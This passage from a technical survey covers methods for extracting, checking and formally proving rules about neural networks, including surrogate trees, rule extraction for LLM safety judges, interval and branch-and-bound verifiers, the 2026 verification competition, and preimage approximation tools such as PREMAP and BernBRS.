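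An auditor also cannot replace the network when reporting on a system that another company already uses. The auditor needs to know whether the extracted rules hold for the network.

### Checking the rules against the network

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, considers three problems: whether a set of extracted rules holds for the network, whether the rules are consistent with each other, and whether they determine the output for every input. Wurm shows that most versions of these problems are co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm can confirm every true rule efficiently.

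Checking rules can be worthwhile even when they fit all the data. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) tests short programs that describe small circuits in a language model. One program was meant to predict which quotation mark the circuit would choose, and another dealt with brackets. Both agreed with the circuit on 100% of a finite dataset. A solver then found an input where the circuit chose a single quote and the quotation-mark program chose a double quote. The solver certified the bracket program, but only for a small stand-in network or a finite table of the circuit's behavior, and proving a rule about the full network is harder.

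When proof is infeasible, simulation can provide some evidence. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) extracted decision trees from the policies of five simulated drones that search a grid for targets. The trees had a fidelity of 97.9%. Using a model checker, a program that calculates how likely a system is to reach given states, they found a collision probability of 0.3% for the trees. They then ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and measured a collision rate of 0.2%.

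Fidelity alone could not have justified applying the first figure to the networks, because in the worst case every disagreement could lead to a collision. With disagreements on 2.1% of decisions over 200 steps, the bound on the collision probability is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The actual result was much better because 68% of the disagreements occurred in crowded areas and only 7% when drones were close to colliding. The trees were less accurate about success, giving a 43.8% chance of capturing every target, compared with 48.2% for the networks.

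The simulations also estimated the networks' collision rate directly, so the trees were not needed to find it. The trees are useful because people can inspect them and rerun the model checker with different starting positions. But Farooq and Iqbal caution that their results do not cover unusual starts, such as drones that begin in a cluster, where the trees could match the networks less closely.

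### Rules for language models that act as judges

A tree that imitates a controller can test quantities such as speed and distance. A language model's input is text, so the surrogate first needs useful concepts to test. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called GloVE, applied to models that judge whether text is harmful and have only two possible outputs.

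GloVE first explains individual decisions. A second language model proposes concepts for and against each verdict. LIME, a standard tool, estimates which words in the text influenced the judge, and another language model call discards any concept that those words don't support. For example, when one judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking, the explanation was that it did so because of "cutting off heads" despite the "culinary context".

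GloVE then combines these explanations into general rules. It groups similar concepts, prompts a language model for labels that could cover each group, and uses a separate checker to choose the label that the most concepts support. The rules have the form "harmful if the text contains concept A, despite concept B".

Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE's rules on seven datasets. For the judge Granite Guardian, the rules' fidelity ranged from 0.71 to 0.98, compared with 0.22 to 0.71 for a baseline that built a tree from individual words. For LlamaGuard, GloVE's fidelity ranged from 0.57 to 0.97, but the baseline's was higher on five of the seven datasets.

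These scores can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If a judge flags 97% of a dataset, the rule "always harmful" has a fidelity of 0.97. The F1 score helps reveal this problem because it is low when rules find few of the examples in a chosen class. On one dataset, the baseline agreed with LlamaGuard slightly more often than GloVE did (63% against 60%), but its F1 score was 0.08 and GloVE's was 0.66.

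Gajcin and colleagues also pasted unrelated text around the prompts. On one dataset, this reduced Granite Guardian's accuracy by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by 4. They count this as robustness, which is desirable in a replacement for the judge, but an auditor needs rules that reproduce the judge's weaknesses, and these rules did not reproduce this one. Without the added text, the rules and the judge were about equally accurate on the full dataset. If that was also true of the test sample, the two must have disagreed on roughly a third or more of the padded prompts.

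The rules did not clearly help people predict the judge either. Eighteen participants saw either GloVE's rules or the baseline's and guessed the judge's verdict on ten prompts. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE's rules and 58% with the baseline's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random guessing between two verdicts would be right 50% of the time.

### Rules tied to activations inside the model

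GloVE treats the judge as a closed box, so Rudin's second argument applies to it: the rules may match the outputs while using concepts that the judge does not. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, try to connect rules to the model's internal workings. Their method, MechaRule, has four stages:

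1. Learn rules that predict when the model succeeds at a task. A language model proposes the conditions, such as "the first number is divisible by 3".
2. Use these rules to divide the inputs into contrasting groups, and shortlist internal activations that may matter.
3. Replace groups of activations with average values and see whether the outcome changes. If it changes often enough, divide the group in half and repeat until single activations remain.
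4. For each activation found, learn a rule that predicts on which inputs replacing it changes the outcome.

In comparisons, the search with group tests needed about 2% as many tests as testing every shortlisted activation separately. It found 97% of the activations with the strongest effects (129 of 133), but only 66% of all those above the threshold. It did worst at finding activations whose replacement corrects a wrong answer. For example, it found 11 of 168 for arithmetic on the language model Qwen2-7B.

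Sovrano and colleagues applied MechaRule to arithmetic and to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful help. Across three models with up to 7 billion parameters, it located 1,749 influential activations. For 399 of them, the final rule passed a test on new inputs, with a correlation of at least 0.70 between predicted and actual changes. The other activations affected the outcome, but the method found no sufficiently reliable rule for predicting when they would.

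As a control, Sovrano and colleagues scrambled the success labels before learning the starting rules, and the number of final rules that passed fell to 124. When they used no starting rules and instead grouped inputs by similarity inside the model, 342 final rules passed. Good starting rules therefore helped, but much of the method's success did not depend on them.

MechaRule's final rules predict when a change inside the network would alter the outcome, whereas those of VIPER and GloVE predict what the unaltered network does. The replacement tests show that the outcome depends on the activation, which a surrogate fitted only to inputs and outputs can't establish. But the conditions in each rule are still chosen from a limited vocabulary by statistical fit, so an activation that responds to one property of a prompt could receive a rule about another property that usually occurs with it.

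## Proving that a rule holds of the network itself

The rules in the last two sections came from inputs that were recorded or tried. A proof has to cover the untried inputs as well. Even a small region, such as d between 0 and 3, contains infinitely many states, so a prover can't run the network on each one and must instead calculate something that is true of all of them at once.

In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) use "verification" for proving that a rule holds of the network and "falsification" for only searching for inputs that break the rule.

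### Bounding the score over a whole region

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to cover a region. It replaces each input with a range and pushes the ranges through the network layer by layer. At each neuron, it computes the smallest and largest values the weighted sum could take, then applies ReLU to both. The final range is certain to contain every score the network can produce in the region.

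Take the rule "when d is between 0 and 3 and v is between 5 and 8, the policy brakes".

- v − d lies between 5 − 3 = 2 and 8 − 0 = 8, and ReLU leaves both ends unchanged.
- v − 9 lies between −4 and −1, so ReLU turns it into zero.
- The score s therefore lies between 2 and 8.

The policy brakes whenever s > 1, so it brakes everywhere in this region. This proves the rule using a few subtractions, without running any tests.

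If we raise the top speed to 10, the first term lies between 2 and 10, and ReLU(v − 9) lies between 0 and 1. The score then lies between 2 − 4 = −2 and 10 − 0 = 10. This range includes scores on both sides of 1, so it neither proves nor disproves the rule. The rule is still true, because the actual scores run from 2 to 9. The lower bound of −2 combines the lowest value of v − d, which requires a speed of 5, with the largest penalty, which requires a speed of 10. The method allows this combination because it bounds the two terms separately, ignoring that both depend on the same speed.

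Many such connections can be lost in a deep network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that the bounds can be quite weak for networks in general. They found that a network can adapt to the method if its training rewards tight bounds, and they used this to train large image classifiers with provable guarantees. An auditor who receives a finished network can't assume it was trained this way.

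### Splitting the region

Branch-and-bound deals with loose bounds by dividing the problem:

1. Compute bounds for the region.
2. If the bounds prove the rule there, the region is finished.
3. If the search comes across a counterexample, stop, because the rule is false.
4. Otherwise, split the region and repeat the steps on each part.

For the braking policy, one split at v = 9 is enough. At speeds from 5 to 9, the penalty is zero and s lies between 2 and 9. At speeds from 9 to 10, v − d is at least 6 and the penalty is at most 4, so s lies between 2 and 10. Both ranges are above 1, which proves the rule for all speeds from 5 to 10.

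The same bounds also apply to the randomized version of the policy. A score of at least 2 throughout the region means that the car brakes with a probability of at least 73% everywhere in it. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) bounds action probabilities over groups of states in this way, and splits groups whose bounds are too loose.

The split at v = 9 works well because the second neuron switches on there, meaning its output goes from zero to above zero. Once every neuron's status (on or off) is fixed, a ReLU network reduces to a linear formula, whose lowest value over a region with straight edges is easy to find. Verifiers can therefore split on a neuron's status instead of an input's value. This matters for networks with many inputs because halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 parts, but doing the same for the 3,072 inputs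 of a small color image gives 2³⁰⁷². Neurons that keep the same status throughout the region need no split.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every rule it claims to prove is true. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it proves every true rule and finds a counterexample to every false one. Interval bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, as the failure at −2 to 10 showed. Branch-and-bound over neurons is also complete for ReLU networks and linear conditions, because the neurons have finitely many on/off combinations and each leaves a linear problem.

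These definitions describe a method, but the programs that implement it can have bugs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on thousands of test rules. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94.

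The winner's error came in a benchmark called SoundnessBench, whose designers plant counterexamples that standard searches struggle to find. Such benchmarks are necessary because one run of the network confirms a counterexample, but an answer of "the rule holds" usually comes with nothing that can be run to check it. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

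One entry, SobolBox, uses sampling instead of proof. It samples the region, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports that the rule holds if the range of sampled outputs contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so the method is unsound, as its developer acknowledges. It gave this answer 204 times in the main track, and the organizers penalized it for only two answers of any kind. An auditor could reasonably treat such an answer as strong evidence, but it can't rule out a small region of violations like the braking policy's triangle.

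Even a sound proof usually concerns an idealized network. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a score very close to the threshold could fall on the other side when the network runs.

### Using a counterexample to narrow a rule

The rule "when d < v − 1, the policy brakes" fails in the triangle above speed 9. A verifier would return a state from that triangle as a counterexample, perhaps d = 6 and v = 9.9, where the score is 3.9 − 3.6 = 0.3 and the policy drives on.

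Trimming the rule to exclude the speed of each counterexample might never end, because there are exceptions at every speed above 9. If we try again with v < 9.9, for example, the verifier could return d = 6.5 and v = 9.8, where the score is 0.1.

A better approach is to look at what the network did with the counterexample. That state turned the second neuron on, so we can restrict the rule to states where the neuron is off, which means v ≤ 9. The new rule, "when d < v − 1 and v ≤ 9, the policy brakes", is true, and the verifier can prove it at once. It covers 83% of the braking states. A second rule, "when v > 9 and d < 35 − 3v, the policy brakes", covers the rest.

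Narrowing makes a rule true by excluding the cases that broke it. If an auditor reported only the first new rule, readers would learn that the car brakes properly up to speed 9 but not what happens above it. The discarded counterexample also belongs in the report because it is the best evidence of the fault.

### Learning rules from neurons

Gopinath and colleagues built this kind of narrowing into a method for discovering rules, which later became the Prophecy tool. The person using it names a behavior, such as a particular output, and the method looks for conditions that guarantee it:

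1. Run the network on many inputs and record its output and which neurons in a chosen layer are on.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the output from these on/off statuses. Each path that makes no mistakes on the data becomes a candidate rule.
3. Ask a solver to prove the candidate for every input.
4. If the solver finds a counterexample, fix the status of more neurons and try again. The method first adds the neurons that had the same status for all the recorded inputs the rule covers. If that fails, it fixes the whole layer to match one recorded input, and if that fails too, it discards the rule.

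In the braking example, suppose every recorded braking state had a speed of 9 or less. The second neuron would be off in all of them, so step 4 would add "the second neuron is off", which is the repair we made by hand.

Gopinath and colleagues also extract rules about inputs. If a pattern fixes every neuron from the first layer up to some later layer, it translates into linear inequalities on the inputs. In the braking policy, "the first neuron is on and the second is off" becomes "v > d and v ≤ 9".

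### What Prophecy has proved

The main case study was one of the 45 networks in ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid collisions. The network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. From 384,221 recorded inputs, the decision trees produced about 45,000 candidate patterns in under five minutes. Gopinath and colleagues describe the proof of one fifth-layer pattern for the output "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), which covered about 109,000 of the recorded inputs. The solver proved it within five minutes, but only after two rounds of narrowing that fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

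They also proved 3,600 rules about inputs, each in about a minute. Together these rules covered 5,532 recorded inputs, or about 1.5 per rule. To make the rules readable, the researchers fitted a box inside each rule's region. One box covers intruders between 37,087 and 60,760 feet away that are flying in the opposite direction, with narrower limits on their angle and on both aircraft's speeds. The network's advice is "clear of conflict" everywhere in the box. Experts on the system confirmed that some of the properties found this way were valid and new to them.

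A study of handwritten digits produced 30 rules for a small network, 22 about inputs and eight about layers. Ten of the input rules each covered 12 or fewer training images, while every layer rule covered more than 3,000. The images under one input rule looked alike, but a layer rule could group differently written versions of the same digit.

*Prophecy*, the 2025 paper on the tool, describes a more automated version that uses a solver called Marabou. The tool first tries to prove a rule over the full range of values in the supporting data. If that fails, it fixes the layer's values to those of one example, and if that also fails, it fixes the input as well. This procedure always ends in a proof, but a proof from the last stage covers a single input and shows only what running the network once would show. Even a proof from the first stage leaves out inputs that match the pattern but fall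 outside the range of the data, and an auditor may care most about these unusual inputs.

On another digit classifier, the tool took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 that had 12 conditions and covered 4,332 training images. For a rule about the digit 2, the solver showed within 20 minutes that the network could not rank any digit from 4 to 9 above 2, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

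The paper also applies the tool to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The tool learned rules from 263,168 values in an inner layer to predict when CLIP would correctly tell cars from trucks. CLIP was right on 100% of the training images that one rule selected, but on only 67% of the new images it selected. With so many values to choose from, a rule can fit a few hundred examples perfectly and still do much worse on new ones. The paper reports no proofs for these rules.

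### Easier to prove, harder to read

A rule about neurons is easier to prove because it starts partway through the network. If a layer's pattern guarantees the output no matter what produced the pattern, the solver can ignore all the earlier layers. The solver also doesn't have to split on neurons whose status the rule fixes.

Rules stated as neuron patterns can be hard to read. In a network with one inner layer, "the second neuron is off" translates into "v ≤ 9". But in the fifth layer of the collision-avoidance network, each of the 48 conditions depends on all five inputs through four earlier layers. In terms of those inputs, the pattern is a union of many separate regions. The solver has proved that these regions all lead to "clear of conflict", but a person reading the rule still doesn't know which aircraft positions it covers.

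A layer rule can still help prove a readable one. To prove that region P leads to behavior Q, a solver can show that every input in P produces the layer pattern, and that the pattern produces Q. For one required property of the collision-avoidance network, this cut the proof time from 31 minutes to seven. For another, a direct proof had not finished after 12 hours. The layer pattern covered only part of that region, so Gopinath and colleagues divided the work into parallel jobs, the longest of which took 2 hours and 10 minutes. Both final statements concern distances, angles and speeds, so a reader can ignore the neurons used to prove them.

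### How large a network provers can handle

Provers have improved much since then. Tools in the 2026 competition had 116 seconds for each rule about the collision-avoidance networks, and three settled all 186. They proved 139 rules and found counterexamples to the other 47. Across the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 rules. Like the other leading tools, it combines branch-and-bound with linear relaxation, which gives tighter bounds than intervals. A deliberately simple entry that computed similar bounds without branching proved 544 rules, while the winner proved 1,982.

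| Networks | Parameters | What each rule covers | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated drone | 275 | A band of states | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | The whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight changes to one image | 123 of 200 |
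| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Slight changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels of one image | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The third-placed tool, PyRAT, settled 15 of the 18 rules for VGG-16 but only 8 of the 80 for the drone network, which is about 500,000 times smaller. Another benchmark contains existing networks rewritten to compute the same function but have more neurons that can switch on or off within the region. The rewritten networks are harder to verify than the originals.

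The size of the region a proof covers also matters. Each VGG-16 proof covers variations on one photograph, so 18 of them reveal almost nothing about how the network treats other photographs. The rules proved for control tasks cover every state within set limits, which is much closer to what someone recovering a policy's rules wants, but those networks have at most a few thousand parameters and six inputs.

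Rules are harder to prove for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The competition used transformers cut down to two or three layers, and the winner still left 77 of 200 rules unsettled. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but a wrong answer of "holds" was unlikely to be caught on this benchmark because its designers had removed images for which they could find a counterexample. ACT was also penalized for ten answers on other benchmarks.

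AI may speed up the development of provers. Anthropic's Claude Code, directed by two researchers, wrote most of Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck came second overall and settled 3,108 rules in the main track, and none of its answers was penalized.

The competition has a language benchmark of small classifiers that determine, for example, whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The rules require the classifier to give the same output everywhere in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 rules and found 662 to be false. But the proofs cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produced the numbers. A new paraphrase could fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence a person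 could write.

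## Computing the set of inputs that produce a behavior

The provers in the last section check a rule that someone has already proposed. Computing a preimage instead finds the regions of inputs that produce a behavior, such as all the states where a policy brakes.

### Exact preimages

A ReLU network is linear wherever the on/off pattern of its neurons stays the same. Within one pattern, an output condition such as s > 1 becomes a linear inequality on the inputs, and so does each condition that keeps a neuron on or off. Together these inequalities define a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides (called a polytope if it is bounded, and a polygon if it is also two-dimensional). The preimage is a union of these polyhedra, with at most one from each pattern.

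Forets and Schilling compute the pieces by working backward from the output, one layer at a time. In the braking policy, write a for the output of the neuron ReLU(v − d) and b for the output of ReLU(v − 9). The policy brakes when a − 4b > 1. Undoing the ReLUs means going through the four on/off patterns:

- Both neurons off: a and b are zero, and 0 > 1 is false, so this pattern contributes nothing.
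- Only b on: a − 4b is negative, so this pattern contributes nothing either.
- Only a on: the condition becomes v − d > 1, which gives the triangle d < v − 1 with v ≤ 9.
- Both on: the condition becomes 36 − 3v − d > 1, which gives the trapezoid d < 35 − 3v with v > 9.

In a deeper network, the algorithm repeats this for every layer, and each piece it has found so far can break into several more.

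Sometimes the pieces can be merged into a shorter description. The triangle and the trapezoid together form one polygon, so the policy brakes exactly when d < v − 1 and d < 35 − 3v. An algorithm that handles each pattern separately returns two rules for this polygon, although one is enough.

The bigger problem is the number of patterns, which can reach 2^(kn) in a network with k layers of n ReLU neurons. Zhang and colleagues timed an exact method on a network that assigns a car's position to one of four parking lots. The network has 20 inner neurons, so it has up to about a million patterns. The preimages of the four lots contained only 7 to 20 polytopes each, but computing a preimage took about 53 minutes on average. For networks with 21 inner neurons that advise pilots when to climb or descend, the average was 131 polytopes and 106 minutes. The method could not handle controllers with 128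 inner neurons.

Forets and Schilling noticed that most of the pieces are empty in networks with many neurons per layer. They suggest following one branch at a time and backtracking from dead ends, which gives an inner approximation. For an outer approximation, they enclose intermediate results in boxes. In a small example, the box method was about 100 times as fast as the exact algorithm but gave a coarser result.

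### Two lines for each neuron

PREMAP, Zhang and colleagues' tool, doesn't need to go through the patterns. It uses linear relaxation, which the leading provers also use, and encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and u throughout the region. If l and u are both positive or both negative, the ReLU is already linear there. If l is negative and u is positive, then

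αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α that the tool can adjust.

In the braking policy, v − 9 lies between −9 and 1, so the upper line for ReLU(v − 9) is v/10. For ReLU(v − d), we can choose α = 1, which gives the lower line v − d. The score adds ReLU(v − d) and subtracts four times ReLU(v − 9), so a lower bound on the score combines the lower line of one with the upper line of the other:

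s ≥ (v − d) − 4(v/10) = 0.6v − d

Wherever 0.6v − d is above 1, the true score must be above 1 too. This proves the rule "whenever d < 0.6v − 1, the policy brakes", and the region where the rule applies is an inner approximation of the preimage. Its area is 20.8, which is 54% of the true braking region's area of 38.5. Zhang and colleagues call this ratio coverage. It is at most 100% for an inner approximation and at least 100% for an outer one.

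The opposite choice of lines gives an upper bound on the score, s ≤ (v − d + 10)/2, which exceeds 1 only when d < v + 8. The region d < v + 8 is a valid outer approximation, but it rules out only 2% of the square.

Many behaviors involve several output conditions. For example, a controller with four actions fires its main engine when that action's score is higher than each of the other three. PREMAP computes one linear bound per condition. Each bound defines a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the approximation is the polytope where all the half-spaces overlap.

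### Enlarging the approximation

The slope α can greatly affect the approximation. With α = 0.5 for ReLU(v − d), the inner approximation of the braking region is empty. Ordinary provers tune the slopes to improve the bound at the worst point in the region, since one counterexample is enough to disprove a rule. PREMAP tunes them to make an inner approximation as large as possible, or an outer one as small as possible.

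To do this, it samples N inputs from the region and estimates what share of them the polytope contains. A plain count changes only in jumps, which gives an optimizer no direction to follow. PREMAP therefore maximizes a smooth version:

(1/N) Σⱼ σ(minᵢ gᵢ(xⱼ))

Here xⱼ is a sampled input and gᵢ is the lower bound for the i-th output condition, written so that the condition holds when gᵢ is above zero. For braking, g is 0.6v − d − 1. The function σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so a sample just outside the polytope still receives some weight. PREMAP also replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation.

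A single polytope is seldom a good fit, so PREMAP divides the region:

1. Find the part of the region where the approximation differs most in volume from the true preimage, judging by the samples.
2. Split that part in two.
3. Compute new lines for each half, which are usually tighter because the ranges are narrower, and build a polytope from them.
4. Stop when the union of polytopes reaches a target coverage or the number of steps reaches a limit. Otherwise, return to step 1.

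Stopping the run at any time still leaves a valid approximation, because each polytope is valid on its own. The samples only guide the search, so a bad sample can make the result smaller than it could have been, but it can't make an inner approximation of the braking states include a state where the car keeps driving.

Input splitting, one of the two ways PREMAP can split, halves the range of one input. For the braking policy, halving the speed range at 5 raises the inner coverage from 54% to 79%, and halving the upper part again at 7.5 raises it to 92%, with three polygons. Further halving brings the coverage closer to 100% but never reaches it, because no sequence of halvings splits the range at exactly v = 9.

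Neuron splitting, as in the last section, can cut the square at exactly v = 9, where ReLU(v − 9) switches on. Neither side then needs a relaxation for that neuron, so the two polygons together recover the entire braking region.

How much a split helps depends on the neuron. PREMAP picks the one that divides the samples most evenly. In the braking policy, that is ReLU(v − d), which is active in half of the square. Splitting on it leaves the inner coverage at 54% but shrinks the outer approximation from d < v + 8 to d < v − 1, with a coverage of 105%.

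### Results for small controllers

Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP with input splitting on the parking and aircraft networks and on three larger controllers. One balances a pole on a cart, one lands a spacecraft on the moon, and one, called Dubins rejoin, steers an aircraft into formation with another. For these three, the targets were 75% for inner coverage and 125% for outer coverage, and the table shows the widest region tested.

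| Network | Inner neurons | Inner approximation | Outer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking (average) | 20 | 4 polytopes, 94.5%, 1.1 s | 4 polytopes, 108.1%, 1.1 s |
| Aircraft advice (average) | 21 | 15 polytopes, 90.8%, 10.8 s | 1 polytope, 104.1%, 1.0 s |
| Cart-pole | 128 | 66 polytopes, 75.5%, 31 s | 22 polytopes, 124.6%, 11 s |
| Lunar lander | 128 | 97 polytopes, 75.1%, 76 s | 90 polytopes, 124.9%, 72 s |
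| Dubins rejoin | 512 | 677 polytopes, 75.0%, 590 s | 43 polytopes, 124.4%, 42 s |

For the parking network, PREMAP was almost 3,000 times as fast as the exact method and missed about 5% of the preimage.

The coverage figures apply only to the chosen region. The cart-pole result, for example, concerns a cart that is stationary or moving right while its pole leans and swings left. A wider region requires more computation. For the Dubins controller, a region one third as wide in one input needed 211 polytopes and about three minutes. The number of polytopes for this controller rose sharply as the target coverage approached 100%.

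When a prover reports only that a rule is false, a preimage can show where the rule still holds. In one cart-pole region, the prover α,β-CROWN reported that a rule was false. In under four seconds, PREMAP produced two polytopes that cover about 95% of the states in that region where the network follows the rule.

### INVPROP and outer approximations

INVPROP, a tool from 2023, originally computed only outer approximations. It uses the output condition to tighten the bounds on inner neurons. For example, to find when a car brakes, the tool can exclude neuron values that are incompatible with braking and so start with tighter linear bounds.

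INVPROP produced slightly better outer approximations than PREMAP on the parking network, with a coverage of 105.9% in 0.8 seconds. But Zhang and colleagues explain that refining every layer's bounds this way takes time that grows with the square of the number of layers.

A tool that computes only outer approximations can still be used to produce an inner one because, as the first section explained, an "only when" rule about driving on is also a "whenever" rule about braking. Zhang and colleagues ran INVPROP on the opposite of each output condition and kept the inputs outside the set it returned.

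A later version of INVPROP supports both kinds of approximation directly, but PREMAP did better on the controllers. In a test on Dubins rejoin, PREMAP covered 76.5% of the preimage with 20 polytopes in 13 seconds, while INVPROP covered 44% with 295 polytopes after six minutes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how PREMAP chooses where to split, and they suggest combining its splitting method with INVPROP's tighter bounds.

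### What lies between the two approximations

An inner and an outer approximation together divide the inputs into three groups: those that certainly produce the behavior, those that certainly don't, and those that remain undecided. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a network that flags inputs unlike its training data. Earlier work with INVPROP had proved that the network flags certain inputs as outliers, but could only identify the rest as probable non-outliers. By adding an inner approximation, Björklund and colleagues also proved that the network accepts certain inputs.

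The undecided zone can also help locate a fault. Suppose an auditor runs PREMAP on the braking policy with targets of 90% and 110%. The inner run can stop with the three polygons that cover 92%, and the outer run with d < v − 1. The two results agree at every speed up to 7.5. Above that speed, the undecided zone is a triangle with 5% of the square's area. The policy wrongly drives on in two fifths of this triangle, so a random test there has a 40% chance of finding the fault, compared with 2% in the whole square.

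But a reader could not detect the fault from the outer rule alone. Both runs would also have met their targets, so the tool would stop searching. When targets are based on volume, the tool leaves small regions until last, so it may miss a dangerous region that is small.

### Images and convolutional networks

Images have too many inputs for input splitting to work well, so Zhang and colleagues used neuron splitting on a handwritten-digit classifier with 600 inner neurons. When the region contained every image whose pixels each differed from one original by at most 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1, PREMAP covered 75% of the correctly classified images with 563 polytopes in about six minutes. It covered only 43%, with 678 polytopes, when a 4 × 4 patch in the center of the image could take any values.

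Convolutional networks, a standard type for images, are harder because they have many more neurons. In the ones Björklund and colleagues tested, the first layer alone has 28,800. Their tool, PREMAP2, changes PREMAP in several ways:

- It scores neurons mainly by how much error their relaxation adds, instead of how evenly they divide the samples.
- When it splits on a neuron, it works out what the split implies for earlier layers and tightens their bounds as well.
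- It draws new samples when repeated splitting has left too few in a part of the region.
- It settles several neurons at once when all the samples fall on the same side of each.

The new scores helped most when Björklund and colleagues switched the changes on and off, and the shortcut for settling several neurons also helped.

The tests used photographs of traffic signs in which a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels could take any colors. Within ten minutes, PREMAP2 reached 90% inner coverage in 85% of cases for a fully connected network and 70% for a convolutional one. PREMAP, adapted to run on convolutional networks, did so in 50% and 36% of cases. Each case concerns only one photograph, like each image proof in the last section.

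PREMAP2 also performed far better than PREMAP on the controllers when both tools were restricted to neuron splitting. In ten minutes, PREMAP2 covered 47% of the Dubins preimage, while PREMAP covered none. However, Zhang and colleagues had already covered 75% of the preimage in the same region in about three minutes using input splitting. For controllers with few inputs, the type of split can matter more than the version of the tool.

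### Networks with millions of parameters

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes preimages for image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters. Each neuron in these networks applies a Bernstein polynomial instead of ReLU. The polynomial is written so that its smallest and largest coefficients bound its values, which lets a program bound each neuron quickly, even over a narrow range.

The BernBRS tool encloses each neuron's polynomial between two parallel lines. Because the lines are parallel, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on an output is the same for every input in the region. This gap is a sum with one term per neuron. Each term is the distance between the neuron's two lines multiplied by how strongly the output bound depends on that neuron. The tool uses the sizes of these terms to split where the estimated reduction in the sum is largest. It computes the inner and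 outer approximations in the same run.

Albool and Shoukry trained some networks with a limit on how sharply the output can change, and others to have tight interval bounds. The regions were small boxes around test images, and they chose the behavior so that about half of each box produced it. The table shows the average inner coverage for networks with four hidden layers.

| Images | Limited sharpness, 100 neurons per layer | Same, 500 per layer | Tight intervals, 100 per layer | Same, 500 per layer |
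|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 63% | 48% | 70% | 14% |
| Traffic signs | 43% | 37% | 16% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 65% | 48% | 25% | 2% |

Coverage was lower at 500 neurons per layer than at 100 in every case. In the worst case, a CIFAR-10 network with 2.3 million parameters, the tool finished and its answer was valid, but the outer approximation was also almost the entire box, so nearly all of the box was left undecided.

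Part of the decline may come from the limit of 400 splits per network. On small networks with two inputs, allowing up to 32,000 parts brought coverage back to 90%, but Albool and Shoukry don't report such a test for the wide image networks.

In the evaluation, BernBRS easily beat the only method it was compared with, an older technique that splits only on inputs. The older technique had an inner coverage of zero in all 108 runs. BernBRS was not compared with PREMAP or INVPROP, which were built for ReLU networks. To use BernBRS on an ordinary ReLU network, an auditor would first have to train a Bernstein network to imitate it.

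### What the TinyBERT result certifies

Albool and Shoukry did this for TinyBERT, a small language model they had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced its last block and classifier with a student Bernstein network, which gave the same label as TinyBERT on 99.2% of test sentences. They then took 43 sentences that both models labeled correctly and asked which replacements for one word would keep the label.

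Each word is represented by 312 numbers when a sentence reaches the last block. BernBRS searched for the preimage of the correct label in a box around the chosen word's numbers. Across the 43 sentences, 6,321 of the candidate words Albool and Shoukry tried fell inside the boxes. BernBRS proved that 6,320 of them keep the label on the student and left the other undecided. TinyBERT kept the label when run on each of the 6,321 altered sentences.

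The certificate applies only to the student. The evidence for TinyBERT is 6,321 successful tests, and Albool and Shoukry say that TinyBERT itself remains unverified. The proof also treats the numbers for the rest of the sentence as fixed, but in TinyBERT, changing a word can alter the numbers for neighboring words before they reach the last block.

The boxes are also small. Each sentence had 21,619 candidate words, which gave about 930,000 possible substitutions, and fewer than 1% of these fell inside a box. The result does not cover the other substitutions, or changes to two words at once.

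### Can a person read hundreds of polytopes?

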